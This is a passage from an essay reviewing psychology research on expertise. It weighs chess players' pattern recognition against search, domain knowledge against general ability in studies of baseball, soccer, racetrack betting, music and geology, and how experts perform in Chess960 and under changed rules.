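The third premise is doubtful for a different reason, because players who are good at recognition may also be good at search. Suppose each skill contributes half of a player's strength, and the two are perfectly correlated because serious players train both. Blitz results would then rank players exactly as slow chess does, even if blitz left no time for search. Anyone using the speed-chess argument would attribute all of the variance to recognition, although it supplied only half of the strength.

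A high correlation between players' blitz strength and their normal ratings does not show that they choose moves as well in blitz as in slow games. The correlation would be perfect even if every player were exactly 300 points weaker in blitz.

Studies of moves and game results provide mixed evidence. Chassy and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall that supports the recognition account. Masters played about as well with roughly 5 seconds a move as with 120, while Class B players got worse. But van Harreveld and colleagues found that rating differences predicted results less well as time limits became tighter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They conclude that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones, because strong players who depended especially heavily on fast processes should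 have kept or increased their advantage. However, hurried games contain more accidents, which would help the weaker player even if time pressure reduced both players' search equally.

Blitz results are good evidence that strong players can do a lot quickly, but they are a poor basis for estimating what percentage of skill comes from recognition.

### What players gain from more time

Comparing a player's first idea with their final choice shows more directly what thinking adds. Moxley, Ericsson, Charness and Krampe did this in 2012, giving players up to five minutes on each position. According to Chassy and colleagues, the stronger players in that study had better first ideas, and in complex positions players at every level tended to improve on them with more thought. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variance in skill and that of the final move for 15.2%, so the final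 choices distinguished strong players from weak ones better than the first ideas did.

Both percentages are low, and Chassy and colleagues suspect that testing more positions would have raised them. They also point out that the first move a player mentions is not a pure measure of intuition. In think-aloud studies, players often spend a couple of minutes taking in the position before they start to search. In the Swiss sample, this phase averaged 1.1 minutes for masters and 4.2 minutes for Class B players.

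In their own experiment, Chassy and colleagues showed 56 positions for only five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. The players judged each position on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and a chess program supplied the correct answers. The players' chess ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in their average error, which is strong evidence that better players see more at a glance.

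World-class players were wrong by 1.17 points on average and candidate masters by 1.58. Someone who called every position equal would have been wrong by 12/7, or 1.71 points, because each of the seven correct answers applied to eight positions. Five seconds was enough to separate the best players from the rest, but candidate masters did only slightly better than this baseline.

Very strong players may gain less from extra time, at least in some positions. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which players gave a quick move, other candidate moves and then a final choice. Time pressure did not lower the quality of the grandmasters' moves, but players at lower levels were particularly vulnerable to it in tactical positions. The study had only 34 players, split into three groups.

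In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them weaker. Each had 15 seconds for a first choice, 45 seconds to list alternatives and another four minutes to decide. They kept their first choice only 37% of the time. In the earlier study, players' first ideas had been better than their later ones, but here the difference was too small to be reliable. Players therefore seem to need considerable skill before their quick choices can be trusted. However, both studies used only four positions, so neither is strong evidence about chess positions in general.

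### Learning to plan in a simpler game

Chess is so complicated that it is hard to tell from a player's moves whether the player searched deeply, judged positions well or simply noticed more. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game to separate these possibilities. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can memorise them all.

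Van Opheusden and colleagues built a computer model of how a person chooses a move. It first gives each position a quick score:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + random noise

Each *f* is a count of some feature on the board, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty, and each *w* is the weight the player gives that feature. The model then searches ahead from the move with the highest score. Suppose two candidate moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first, but the opponent's best reply lowers that move's score to 0.3, so the model turns to the second. It drops moves with low scores and leaves out some features at random, as a distracted person might.

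Fitting the model to a person's moves produces three measures:

- *Planning depth* is the length of the best line of play that the model finds.
- The *feature drop rate* is how often it overlooks a feature.
- *Heuristic quality* is how closely its quick scores match the true values of positions.

The model correctly predicted 41% of people's moves in games it had not been fitted to, even though a player often has dozens of squares to choose from. Its predictions also correlated with how long people thought and where they looked, which makes it more credible as an account of their thinking.

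Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions, never more than two days apart. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, which implies an expected score of 63% against an opponent at their starting rating. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked features. Slightly worse evaluation lowered the ratings by about 7 points. About 15 points of the gain remain unexplained. The estimates for planning and overlooked features each have a standard error of 11 or 12 points, so it is not clear which mattered more.

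The 36 points cannot be neatly assigned to search and everything else to knowledge, nor can planning and attention be neatly grouped together as reasoning. Reliably noticing that three pieces are in a row is close to what chess psychologists call recognition, although the model labels a failure to notice it a lapse of attention. In a separate memory experiment, experienced players were better at reconstructing exactly the features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experience makes these features easier to see, so players evaluate each position faster and have time to look further ahead. On this account, better recognition is one cause of the deeper planning.

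Deeper planning did not always lead to better play, so planning depth is a poor measure of how well somebody plays. Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. They planned about half a move deeper with the longest limit than with the shortest, but their play did not improve. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper. The experiment does not explain why people noticed less when they had more time.

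Van Opheusden and colleagues also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. These players planned deeper and overlooked less as they gained experience, as the laboratory group had, but unlike that group they also improved their evaluation. Their evaluation was worse at the start, with a heuristic quality of 0.48 in their first 20 games compared with 0.53 in the laboratory group's first session. Over the 100 games it rose by roughly enough to close the gap. The laboratory players may have had little left to learn about which features matter.

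The same would not be true of a beginner at chess. Four-in-a-row has a handful of features, and most people can guess that three in a row is better than two. Chess has many features that are not obvious, such as the weaknesses around a castled king, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect chess experts to have learned far more of them. The small negative contribution of evaluation is therefore very weak evidence about fields in which people need years to learn what to look for.

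### How stored patterns change the search

According to Holding, deeper search by strong players was evidence against theories based on pattern recognition. Gobet replies that those theories predict deeper search. A player who gets candidate moves from patterns spends less time generating them and has more time to follow them up.

Considering fewer moves at each turn could let a player search much deeper with similar effort. A middle-game position typically has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 moves at every turn, a full search to two ply covers 35 + 1,225, or 1,260 positions. Considering only three moves at every turn gives 3 + 9 + 27, or 39 positions, in three ply. Considering two gives 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, or 62 positions, in five ply. Real players don't search this evenly, but the Swiss masters' lead of 1.3 ply over the Class A players looks similar to the gain from considering two moves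 instead of three. Choosing the right two moves is the hard part, and it depends on knowledge.

Gobet describes two more ways patterns can help a player look further ahead. First, a pattern may be linked to a sequence of moves, which the player can run through without working out each one. Saariluoma found good evidence of this: when two sequences led to checkmate, masters usually chose the familiar one, even though it was longer. Second, templates may make it easier to keep track of an imagined position, because the player can update a few slots instead of the whole board. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), Gobet adds that templates can compensate for the fading of the imagined board, and that players can search through types of position as well as individual moves.

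Recognising patterns can also shorten search. A player who recognises that a position is winning need not look further. The deepest line in the Swiss study, 23 ply, came from a Class A player, and Gobet suggests the player did not know when to stop. The player could judge who was better only when the line reached a very simple endgame. A master might have made the same judgement much earlier.

Gobet uses these two effects to explain why search seems to increase up to master level and then sometimes decrease. Players first learn which moves go with which patterns, so they search faster and deeper. Later they learn to evaluate more types of position, so they need less search. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to test by measuring search depth, because both deeper and shallower search are consistent with it. Evidence on how many moves players consider, and on their preference for familiar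 sequences, is more useful because it bears on the mechanism.

The four-in-a-row study supports the broader conclusion that search within a field is partly a trained skill. After five sessions, the laboratory players planned about one move deeper and played faster. Their general reasoning ability is unlikely to have changed much that quickly, so the improvement probably came from practice at the game. People may still differ in how well they can search before training, and the study did not test the players' reasoning ability.

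Search therefore can't be counted entirely as reasoning when we ask what an expert would lose without stored knowledge. A strong reasoner who knew only the rules of chess could still work through moves and replies. But without a sense of which moves deserve attention, they couldn't cover every reply to every possible first move in 58 positions, the number a Swiss master searched.

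## Experiments comparing domain knowledge with general ability

To compare domain knowledge with general ability, psychologists have chosen four groups of people, based on whether they are high or low in each, and given every group the same task from the field. The most useful comparison is between people who know the field but have low general ability and people with high general ability who don't know the field. If the knowledgeable people do better, their knowledge has made up for the difference in ability, at least on that task.

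### Child chess experts

In 1978 Michelene Chi compared chess-playing children, aged ten on average, with adults who were chess novices. According to Schneider, Körkel and Weinert, in *Expert Knowledge, General Abilities, and Text Processing*, the adults did better on standard tests of memory span, but the children rebuilt chess positions more accurately. The children were also better at predicting how well they would do.

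Chi compared only child experts and adult novices, so the experiment showed that knowledge could outweigh age but not how much each contributed. In 1993 Wolfgang Schneider, Hans Gruber, Andreas Gold and Klaus Opwis added child novices and adult experts. The experts' advantage was largest on real positions, smaller on random ones, and absent on a board with unfamiliar shapes in place of squares and chess pieces. Only age affected memory for digits. As with adult masters, the children's advantage was specific to chess.

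### Reading about baseball and soccer

Age is a crude measure of general ability. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) measured ability directly with a reading comprehension test. They also gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at an American middle school. They then chose 64 pupils who had scored above the 70th or below the 30th percentile on each test, with 16 in each of the four combinations of high and low scores.

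Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning of baseball. The pupils acted out the plays with wooden figures on a model field, retold the story in their own words, and later summarised it. The table gives the average scores.

| | Correct moves with the figures (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in the summary (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
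| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball did much better than good readers who didn't. On average, high baseball knowledge added 64 ideas to the retelling, while high reading ability added 19.

Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability, and concluded that without baseball knowledge good readers recalled no more than poor ones. That conclusion is too strong, since those good readers retold 20 more ideas than the poor ones, or 41% more. Recht and Leslie tested the effect of ability on all eight of their measures together. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so they did not report a test for each measure. Their published means and standard deviations give an ability difference of about 2.7 standard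 errors for the retelling and 3.1 for the moves with the figures, either of which would normally count as good evidence. Reading ability probably did matter, though much less than knowledge.

Reading ability might have mattered more with a harder text. The passage was at an early fifth-grade level, the examiner helped with unfamiliar words, and Recht and Leslie had excluded poor readers with very weak vocabularies. These were sensible ways to isolate the effect of knowledge, but they also removed some of the usual advantages of being a good reader. The study is famous in debates about teaching, and *Some context on context* (2020) warns against relying on simplified second-hand accounts of it.

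Good readers who knew little about baseball are the closest match to a capable reasoner without specialist knowledge. They retold 52% as many ideas as good readers who knew the game. However, they did know something about baseball, and they could not look up the rules.

Knowledge also helps only when the material draws on it. Schneider and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which James Voss and colleagues had people write passages about baseball and later recall them. People who knew baseball recalled passages by other knowledgeable writers better than novices did, but the two groups recalled passages by novices about equally well. This makes it unlikely that the people who knew baseball simply had better memories.

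Schneider and colleagues ran two larger studies with a story about a soccer game, one with 576 German children and the other with 185. The children were in grades three, five and seven, and a quiz divided them into soccer experts and novices. In the smaller study, the children recalled these percentages of the ideas in the story:

| Grade | Soccer experts | Soccer novices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 32 |
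| 5 | 52 | 33 |
| 7 | 61 | 42 |

Third-grade soccer experts recalled more than seventh-grade novices. When Schneider and colleagues divided the children by their intelligence test scores, they found no effect of general ability in either study. In the larger study, children with higher scores were not detectably better even at drawing inferences or spotting contradictions in the story, although careful readers could spot some of the contradictions without knowing much about soccer. The result was the same when they tested the children again a year later.

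General factors seem to have mattered too. Seventh-grade novices recalled ten percentage points more than third-grade novices, and some of that difference probably came from better reading and reasoning. Among both experts and novices, children who knew more about how to remember a text also recalled more of it.

The novices' disadvantage depended on the task. The original story left out some information that readers had to infer. Novices recalled more of an easier version that didn't require these inferences, while experts did equally well on both versions. On a recognition test, where the children only had to say whether they had seen a sentence before, expertise made no significant difference. Soccer knowledge seems to have helped most when the children had to infer or recall information.

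Experts may also draw on knowledge from outside their field. In a 1985 study of *Star Wars* fans, Mary Means and Voss found that younger experts understood the story as good guys against bad guys, while older experts saw an international conflict with political, moral and military aspects. Someone who lost their specialist knowledge would still have this general understanding and could use it to make sense of what they learned next.

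### The racetrack study

Schneider and colleagues suggest that intelligence tests underestimate people who know only a few fields well, because the tests draw on many fields. The most famous support for this idea is Ceci and Liker's *A Day at the Races* (1986), which reported that adults who regularly bet at the racetrack used very complex reasoning to pick winners, even when their IQ scores were low.

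Ceci and Liker compared 14 experts at handicapping (judging horses' chances) with 16 nonexperts. Hambrick and colleagues give the groups' average IQs as 100.8 and 99.3, both close to the population average of 100. Ceci and Liker argued that even people with IQs in the 80s were doing something like multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs several factors at once to make a prediction. For example, a handicapper might excuse a slow finish on a muddy track, but only for a horse that usually runs badly in mud.

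Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry re-analysed the data in 1988. Among the experts, IQ had a correlation of 0.35 with correctly picking the top horse, or 0.59 after a correction for unreliable measurement. Among the nonexperts the correlation was −0.25, or −0.42 after the correction. The positive correlation among the experts is evidence against the claim that their success has nothing to do with IQ.

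Ceci and Liker subtitled their reply *When the Critics Go Fishing*, accusing their critics of searching the data for a correlation. The complaint has some force, because with 14 people, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.74, so the true correlation could easily be zero. But the interval also includes strong positive correlations, so the study can't show that IQ was unrelated to success either. The similarity of the average IQs is also uncertain. If IQ varied as much among these racegoers as it does in the population, the difference of 1.5 points has a margin of error of about 11 points.

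The study is still good evidence that some people with unremarkable IQ scores can reason in complicated ways about a subject they know well. But a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, by Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn, reported that such knowledge did not transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone pointed out the similarities. So the racegoers' skill at weighing several factors was at least partly tied to what they knew, much as planning in four-in-a-row improved with practice at that game.

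### Does knowledge replace ability or add to it?

Ericsson's theory of deliberate practice, as Ullén and colleagues describe it, holds that ability may affect how well novices perform, but enough practice lets people get round its effects. Psychologists call this the *circumvention-of-limits hypothesis*. The rival view is that knowledge and ability both help at every level of skill. David Hambrick and Elizabeth Meinz defend it in *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge*, where they report that working memory predicts performance even among people with a lot of knowledge and experience.

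A simple equation shows the difference. Let K be a person's knowledge and A their ability, each measured in standard deviations from the average:

performance = a + bK + cA + dKA

One extra standard deviation of ability then adds *c* + *dK* points to performance. If *d* is zero, ability helps everyone equally. If *d* is negative, ability matters less as knowledge grows, as the circumvention hypothesis predicts. For example, if *c* is 4 and *d* is −2, an extra standard deviation of ability adds 8 points for someone two standard deviations below average in knowledge and nothing for someone two above. If *d* is positive, knowledge helps people with more ability more, which psychologists call the "rich-get-richer" pattern.

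The sign of *d* also affects how much a capable reasoner would lose without specialist knowledge. Suppose *b* is 10 and *d* is −2, and two experts' knowledge falls from two standard deviations above average to two below. The expert whose ability is one standard deviation above average loses 32 points, and the one whose ability is one below loses 48. If *d* is +2, these losses swap. So if circumvention is right, strong reasoners would lose the least without specialist knowledge, even though their ability made little visible difference while they had it.

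*d* is hard to measure because it depends on how the task is scored. In Recht and Leslie's experiment, good readers retold 20 more ideas than poor readers when neither group knew much about baseball, and 18 more when both did. On this measure, the effects of ability and knowledge look almost independent. But the same advantages are 41% and 16% in percentage terms, which looks like partial circumvention. An easy task can also create a false impression of circumvention, because experts of every ability will score close to the maximum.

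### Working memory in baseball, music and poker

In 2002 Hambrick and Randall Engle played fictional radio broadcasts of baseball games to adults in three age groups, the youngest 18–39 and the oldest 60 and over. Hahn and Kellogg report in *Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance* (2018) that people with more working memory remembered more of the games, and that this advantage was largest among those who knew the most about baseball. This rich-get-richer pattern is the opposite of what the circumvention hypothesis predicts.

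Hahn and Kellogg then ran a similar experiment with 70 students, using video of real games. Knowledge and working memory both predicted recall, but neither changed the effect of the other. In one condition, the students also had to remember strings of six digits while they described the game. This lowered their average score from 11.2 to 10.1, and more knowledgeable students were no less affected. Because the researchers imposed the digit task, the drop is better evidence that recall uses working memory than the correlation between recall and students' existing differences in working memory.

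However, the average student scored only 16.5 out of 45 on the baseball quiz, so the students were hardly experts. The sample was also too small to measure *d* well. Hahn and Kellogg's estimate was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.68 to 2.21, while the effect of knowledge itself was about 2. The data are therefore consistent with anything from strong circumvention to a strong rich-get-richer effect.

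Meinz and Hambrick's 2010 study of pianists is a better test because it involved a demanding skill, sight-reading, which means playing unfamiliar music straight from the page. Deliberate practice explained 45% of the variance in the pianists' performance, and working memory explained another 7.4%. Practice and working memory were almost uncorrelated, so taking square roots gives correlations with sight-reading of about 0.67 for practice and 0.27 for working memory. One standard deviation more working memory therefore predicted about the same improvement in performance as 0.4 standard deviations more practice. Working memory helped pianists who had practised a lot about as much as those who had practised little.

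In a 2008 study of 52 piano students at a music university, Reinhard Kopiez and Ji In Lee found a correlation of 0.26 between working memory and sight-reading. This is almost exactly the figure implied by Meinz and Hambrick's results, so it doesn't contradict them, even though it was not statistically significant. The smaller studies in this field often differ in statistical significance when their estimates are similar.

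The table compares the pianists with other groups. The percentages are shares of variance explained. "Ability" means working memory for the first three groups and a mixture of working memory, perceptual speed and spatial ability for the pilots.

| Participants | Task | Knowledge or practice | Ability | Did knowledge or practice change the effect of ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pianists | Sight-reading | 45% | 7.4% | No change found |
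| 155 students | Poker skills | 35.8% | 7.1% | No change found |
| 70 students | Recalling baseball videos | 9% | 6% | No change found |
| 86 pilots and 96 non-pilots | Recalling and understanding air traffic control messages | 37% | 29% | No change found |

The figures for pilots are not quite comparable with the others. In that study, the researchers entered ability into the analysis first, so any variance it shared with expertise was attributed to ability. In the other studies, knowledge or practice came first.

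### Geologists, hydrogeologists and soccer players

The best evidence for circumvention comes from a study of geologists. Hambrick, Libarkin and colleagues (2012), in *A Test of the Circumvention-of-Limits Hypothesis in Scientific Problem Solving*, took 67 participants, ranging from undergraduates to experienced professionals, to the Tobacco Root Mountains in Montana. They asked them to map the geological structure of an area by inferring what lay underground from visible features such as rock outcrops. LaDue, Petcovic and colleagues (2014), in *Visuospatial Ability and Geologic Mapping*, report that the participants' average age was 36 and that 55% had worked professionally.

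Among participants with little geological knowledge, those with better visuospatial ability (skill at picturing and manipulating shapes) drew more accurate maps, but this ability made no detectable difference among more knowledgeable participants. The reason may be that experienced geologists recognise a folded layer from a familiar pattern of outcrops, while beginners have to construct the fold in their heads. The task is more realistic than recalling a story, so the result is more relevant to expert work.

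McNeal, Petcovic and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial thinking skills used by hydrogeology practitioners and students*, gave a similar test to 72 people who worked in or studied hydrogeology, the science of underground water. They used data from wells to work out how water was flowing beneath a polluted site and where the pollution would spread. Knowledge explained 34% of the variance in their scores, and two spatial skills explained another 15%. At low levels of knowledge, the better spatial thinkers scored more than 10 points higher on the 45-point task. This gap narrowed as knowledge increased but, unlike the gap among the geologists, did not close.

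One of those two spatial skills may be partly geological knowledge. McNeal and colleagues measured it by asking people to picture the inside of a block of layered rock, which geology students practise. The correlation stayed strong when they removed the part of the main task most similar to this test, but training could still have affected scores on the test. A standard test of mentally rotating objects, which doesn't involve geology, correlated only 0.15 with performance. However, an equally general test, in which people draw the water level in a tilted bottle, measured the other skill and correlated about 0.44 with performance. General spatial ability probably contributed, but the 15% figure may overstate how much.

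A 2003 study by Young Woo Sohn and Stephanie Doane also provides some direct evidence that Ericsson and Kintsch's long-term working memory can make up for limited working memory. The study, described in a 2019 review by Hambrick and colleagues, tested 25 novice and 25 expert pilots. Working memory predicted how well pilots kept track of a flight situation, but only among those who scored low on a test of skilled access to long-term memory.

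Hahn and Kellogg note that support for circumvention has come from studies of practising geologists and flight instructors, and suggest that it may hold for true experts but not for moderately knowledgeable students. More recent evidence from soccer doesn't fit this idea. In *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making*, Glavaš, Pandžić and Domijan (2023) showed video clips to professional, amateur and recreational players and asked for the best next move. At every level of expertise, including among the professionals, players with more working memory decided faster, and were also more accurate when there was distracting noise.

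Comparing experts with novices can also be misleading when both groups are small. In a 2004 study of surgeons performing a simulated task, visuospatial ability had a correlation of 0.39 with rated skill among 48 less experienced surgeons and 0.02 among 45 experienced ones. The difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant, so the study does not clearly show circumvention. Similarly, studies that found no change in the effect of ability may have missed a real one.

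Circumvention therefore probably happens in some tasks, especially those where experts can recognise a pattern that beginners have to work out, but there is little reason to think it is a general rule. In most of these studies, knowledge or practice made a larger difference than ability, and ability still helped people who already knew a lot.

### Recall tasks and self-selected experts

Many of these experiments, including nearly all of those with children, test memory and comprehension. A pupil who reads about a baseball game has to understand what the players did without deciding what they should have done. Domain knowledge is bound to help a great deal with such a text. Ability might matter more when experts face a hard problem that doesn't quite fit anything they know.

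Some of the tasks do involve inference. In a 1979 study that Schneider and colleagues describe, second-graders who knew a lot about snakes read a short text about them. Their advantage over other children was greater on questions whose answers the text only implied than on questions it answered directly. But inferring a fact about snakes is much easier than diagnosing an unusual illness or proving a new theorem. The two geological tasks are closer to that kind of work, and spatial ability clearly helped the less knowledgeable participants in both.

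These experiments also did not assign people to become experts, so the experts and novices may have differed in more than knowledge. In Recht and Leslie's study, 22 of the 32 pupils with high baseball knowledge were boys, compared with 10 of the 32 with low knowledge. The knowledgeable pupils were probably more interested in baseball, and so more willing to concentrate on a story about it. Poor readers who have learned a lot about a sport may be unusually keen or persistent, which would make the effect of knowledge look larger than it is.

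Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching a subject to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices. But a few weeks of lessons would produce well-informed beginners, and the circumvention hypothesis is about people with years of practice.

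## Experiments that take away the use of specialist knowledge

Psychologists can avoid the problem of self-selection by testing the same expert twice, once on a task where their specialist knowledge applies and once on a task where it doesn't. The expert is equally intelligent and persistent both times, so if the tasks are equally hard, a difference in performance should come from the knowledge. Making some of an expert's knowledge useless for a task is probably as close as anyone can get to removing it.

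### Chess players outside their favourite openings

Chess players specialise in particular openings. When White begins by advancing the king's pawn two squares, one master might nearly always reply with the French Defence and another with the Sicilian. The two openings lead to different pawn structures and plans, so after some years these masters will know different kinds of position well, even if their ratings are the same.

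In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) tested expert chess players who had similar general skill but specialised in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems, some from their own speciality and some from outside it. A position that is unfamiliar to one player can be familiar to another, so if both do better on their own positions, the reason can't be that one set was easier.

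On both tasks, players working within their speciality performed at about the level of players one standard deviation (about 200 Elo points) above them in general skill. If this laboratory result carries over to real games, a player who specialises in the opening should average about 0.76 points per game, instead of 0.50, against an equally rated opponent who does not.

Chassy and Gobet conclude that a grandmaster outside their speciality would play only like a master. They extrapolate this from recall and problem solving, and may slightly overstate the loss. Players steer their games towards openings they know, so their ratings already include much of the benefit. A player who gets a favourite opening in three quarters of their games, and plays 200 points better in it, would have a rating about 150 points above their level in other openings. Without the speciality, this player would perform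 about 150 points below their rating rather than 200.

By either figure, the player is still very strong. On the scale that Chassy and Gobet use, the average rated player has 1500 points. A grandmaster rated 2500 has an expected score of 99.7% against that player, and if the grandmaster played at 2300, the expected score would still be 99.0%. The speciality accounts for about one of the five standard deviations between the grandmaster and the average player.

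The other four should not be credited to reasoning. Chassy and Gobet distinguish knowledge with a single use, such as the best twelfth move in one line of the Sicilian, from knowledge with many uses, such as principles, strategies and common tactics. Specialists in the French and the Sicilian both know how to attack a castled king and win simple endings, and they have met plenty of other openings. They can still use all of this knowledge outside their speciality, so the experiment measures the value of only one part of what they know.

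The value of the other layers could be much larger, and we can't find it by adding up the effects of losing each layer separately. Suppose a player will find the right move if they know either a pattern specific to the opening or a more general attacking pattern. Losing one of these patterns does no harm while the other remains, but a player without either could lose the game. An expert who loses a narrow speciality may therefore cope well only because they still have related knowledge.

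The players also searched more deeply and considered fewer alternatives within their speciality than outside it. This is much better evidence that knowledge narrows search than earlier comparisons between masters and weaker players. Those groups may differ in other ways, but here the same people changed how they searched when the positions became less familiar.

Bilalić and his co-authors conclude that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with the problem area than on general strategies. They add that a search for general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed. This second conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which did not involve teaching anybody. And considering more moves when you don't know which are good is itself a sensible general strategy.

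### Shuffling the starting position

Chess960 takes opening knowledge out of real games. It shuffles the pieces on the back row, giving both sides the same arrangement, and leaves the pawns on their usual squares. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then six squares for the queen, then ten ways to place the two knights on the remaining five squares. The king and rooks can fill the last three squares in only one order, so there are 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions.

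The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed Chess960 in 1996 to reduce the role of memorisation. Barthelemy (2025) reports in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* that the first 15 to 20 moves of a top-level game of standard chess often follow known lines. Counting each side's turn separately, that is 30 to 40 ply, roughly twice the 18 ply that Chassy and Gobet found for ordinary masters. Nobody can prepare to that depth for all 960 starting positions.

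There seems to be no careful published comparison of human players' Chess960 results with their ordinary ratings. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a neural network trained on ordinary chess was rated 1539 at Chess960, compared with 2054 at ordinary blitz, but this is weak evidence about people.

Even a good comparison of Chess960 results with ordinary ratings would show only how much more some players depend on opening knowledge than others. If that knowledge is worth 300 points to one player and 100 to another, the first player's lead will shrink by 200 points in Chess960. But as with blitz, the results could still match ordinary ratings if every player became weaker by the same amount, so the comparison would not show how much worse they all play without opening knowledge.

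This requires a measure that does not depend on the opponent. Researchers could use a strong chess program to find how much each move worsens a player's position, then compare the same players' early moves in the two games.

Barthelemy's analysis suggests that this would be a fair comparison, at least on average. The chess program Stockfish gave White an average advantage of 0.33 pawns across the 960 positions, and 0.28 pawns in the ordinary starting position. Barthelemy also estimated how hard it is to find the best move. If the best move is better than the second-best by Δ, the difficulty in bits is

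S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is the smallest difference a player can reliably detect, which Barthelemy sets at a tenth of a pawn for grandmasters. When the two moves are equally good, the difficulty is 1 bit. It falls to 0.45 bits when the gap is a tenth of a pawn and 0.01 bits when it is half a pawn. Over the first ten moves by each side, the totals ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, with ordinary chess near the average. A test based on a few shuffled positions could therefore be misleading, but one that used many of them should be about as hard as ordinary chess in this respect.

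Players can still use some of their knowledge of patterns in Chess960. Castling puts the king and rook on the same squares as in ordinary chess, so familiar arrangements can soon return. A player who does well at Chess960 has shown that they can manage without memorised openings, but they still have the rest of their chess knowledge.

### Changing the rules

Changing a game's rules can make more of an expert's knowledge useless than changing the starting position. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play modified versions of the card game bridge against a computer. Some changes were perceptual, such as renaming the suits. Others altered the deep structure of the game, such as letting whoever played the lowest card start the next round, instead of whoever won the last one.

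Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet review the experiment in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008). Experts had more trouble than novices adapting to the deep changes, while novices had more trouble with the perceptual ones. Frensch and Sternberg argued that experts had practised their usual procedures until they became automatic, and so found it hard to stop using them.

Part of the experts' difficulty may come from their higher starting scores. If experts normally score 80 points and novices 40, a rule that lowers every score by a quarter takes 20 points from the experts and 10 from the novices. But this can't easily explain why the novices had more trouble with the perceptual changes, so the experts probably did depend on procedures that only the deep changes disrupted.

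The experts still beat the novices at the modified game, so whatever abilities they kept helped them more than their old habits may have hurt them. They could presumably still remember which cards had been played and estimate who held the rest. Both depend partly on reasoning, but bridge players also practise them for years.

Experts can perform worse under new rules because their old knowledge no longer helps and may also interfere. Someone who had never learned the old rules would not have this interference. The drop in experts' performance can therefore overstate how much their old knowledge had helped.

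*Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes three experiments in which researchers introduced new tax rules. The rules seem to have interfered with experienced practitioners' reasoning, and the practitioners' performance fell. Introductory tax students learned quickly and improved, but they did not necessarily become better than the practitioners, since they may have started far behind.

Some evidence of this kind has failed to replicate. In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted container, perhaps because their work had taught them to think about liquids in a way that didn't suit the task. A better-controlled replication two years later found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

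Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a good objection to using the study as proof that experts are inflexible in their own field. It matters less for learning how experts perform when their knowledge stops applying, because that requires a related but unfamiliar game.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

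Psychologists test whether knowledge can hinder experts in their own field by giving them problems that have both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They call the tendency to get stuck on the familiar solution the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set.

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a familiar method can keep people from noticing a shorter one. He used puzzles about measuring water. In one, you have to measure exactly 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3. You fill the second jug, then pour off enough to fill the first once and the third twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After five puzzles with the same solution, people got one with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is shorter, and over 80% of people missed it.

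Luchins then gave them a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, such as getting 25 from jugs of 28, 76 and 3. After a few minutes' experience with the introductory puzzles, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done them.

Those people were not experts, but Saariluoma found a similar effect in chess players in 1990. One group of six players was given positions that had both a familiar winning method and a better, less familiar one. They chose the better method 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. A matched group saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar method no longer worked, and found the better solution 69% of the time. Making knowledge of the familiar method useless helped players find a better solution that was well within their ability.

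Bilalić and colleagues found that when a familiar solution was present, chess experts' ability to find the best one fell to about that of players three standard deviations, or 600 Elo points, weaker. A player rated 600 points below an opponent has an expected score of 3%. Stronger experts were less susceptible to the effect. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that experts with more knowledge have more finely differentiated patterns, so they notice details that show when a familiar method is not the best.

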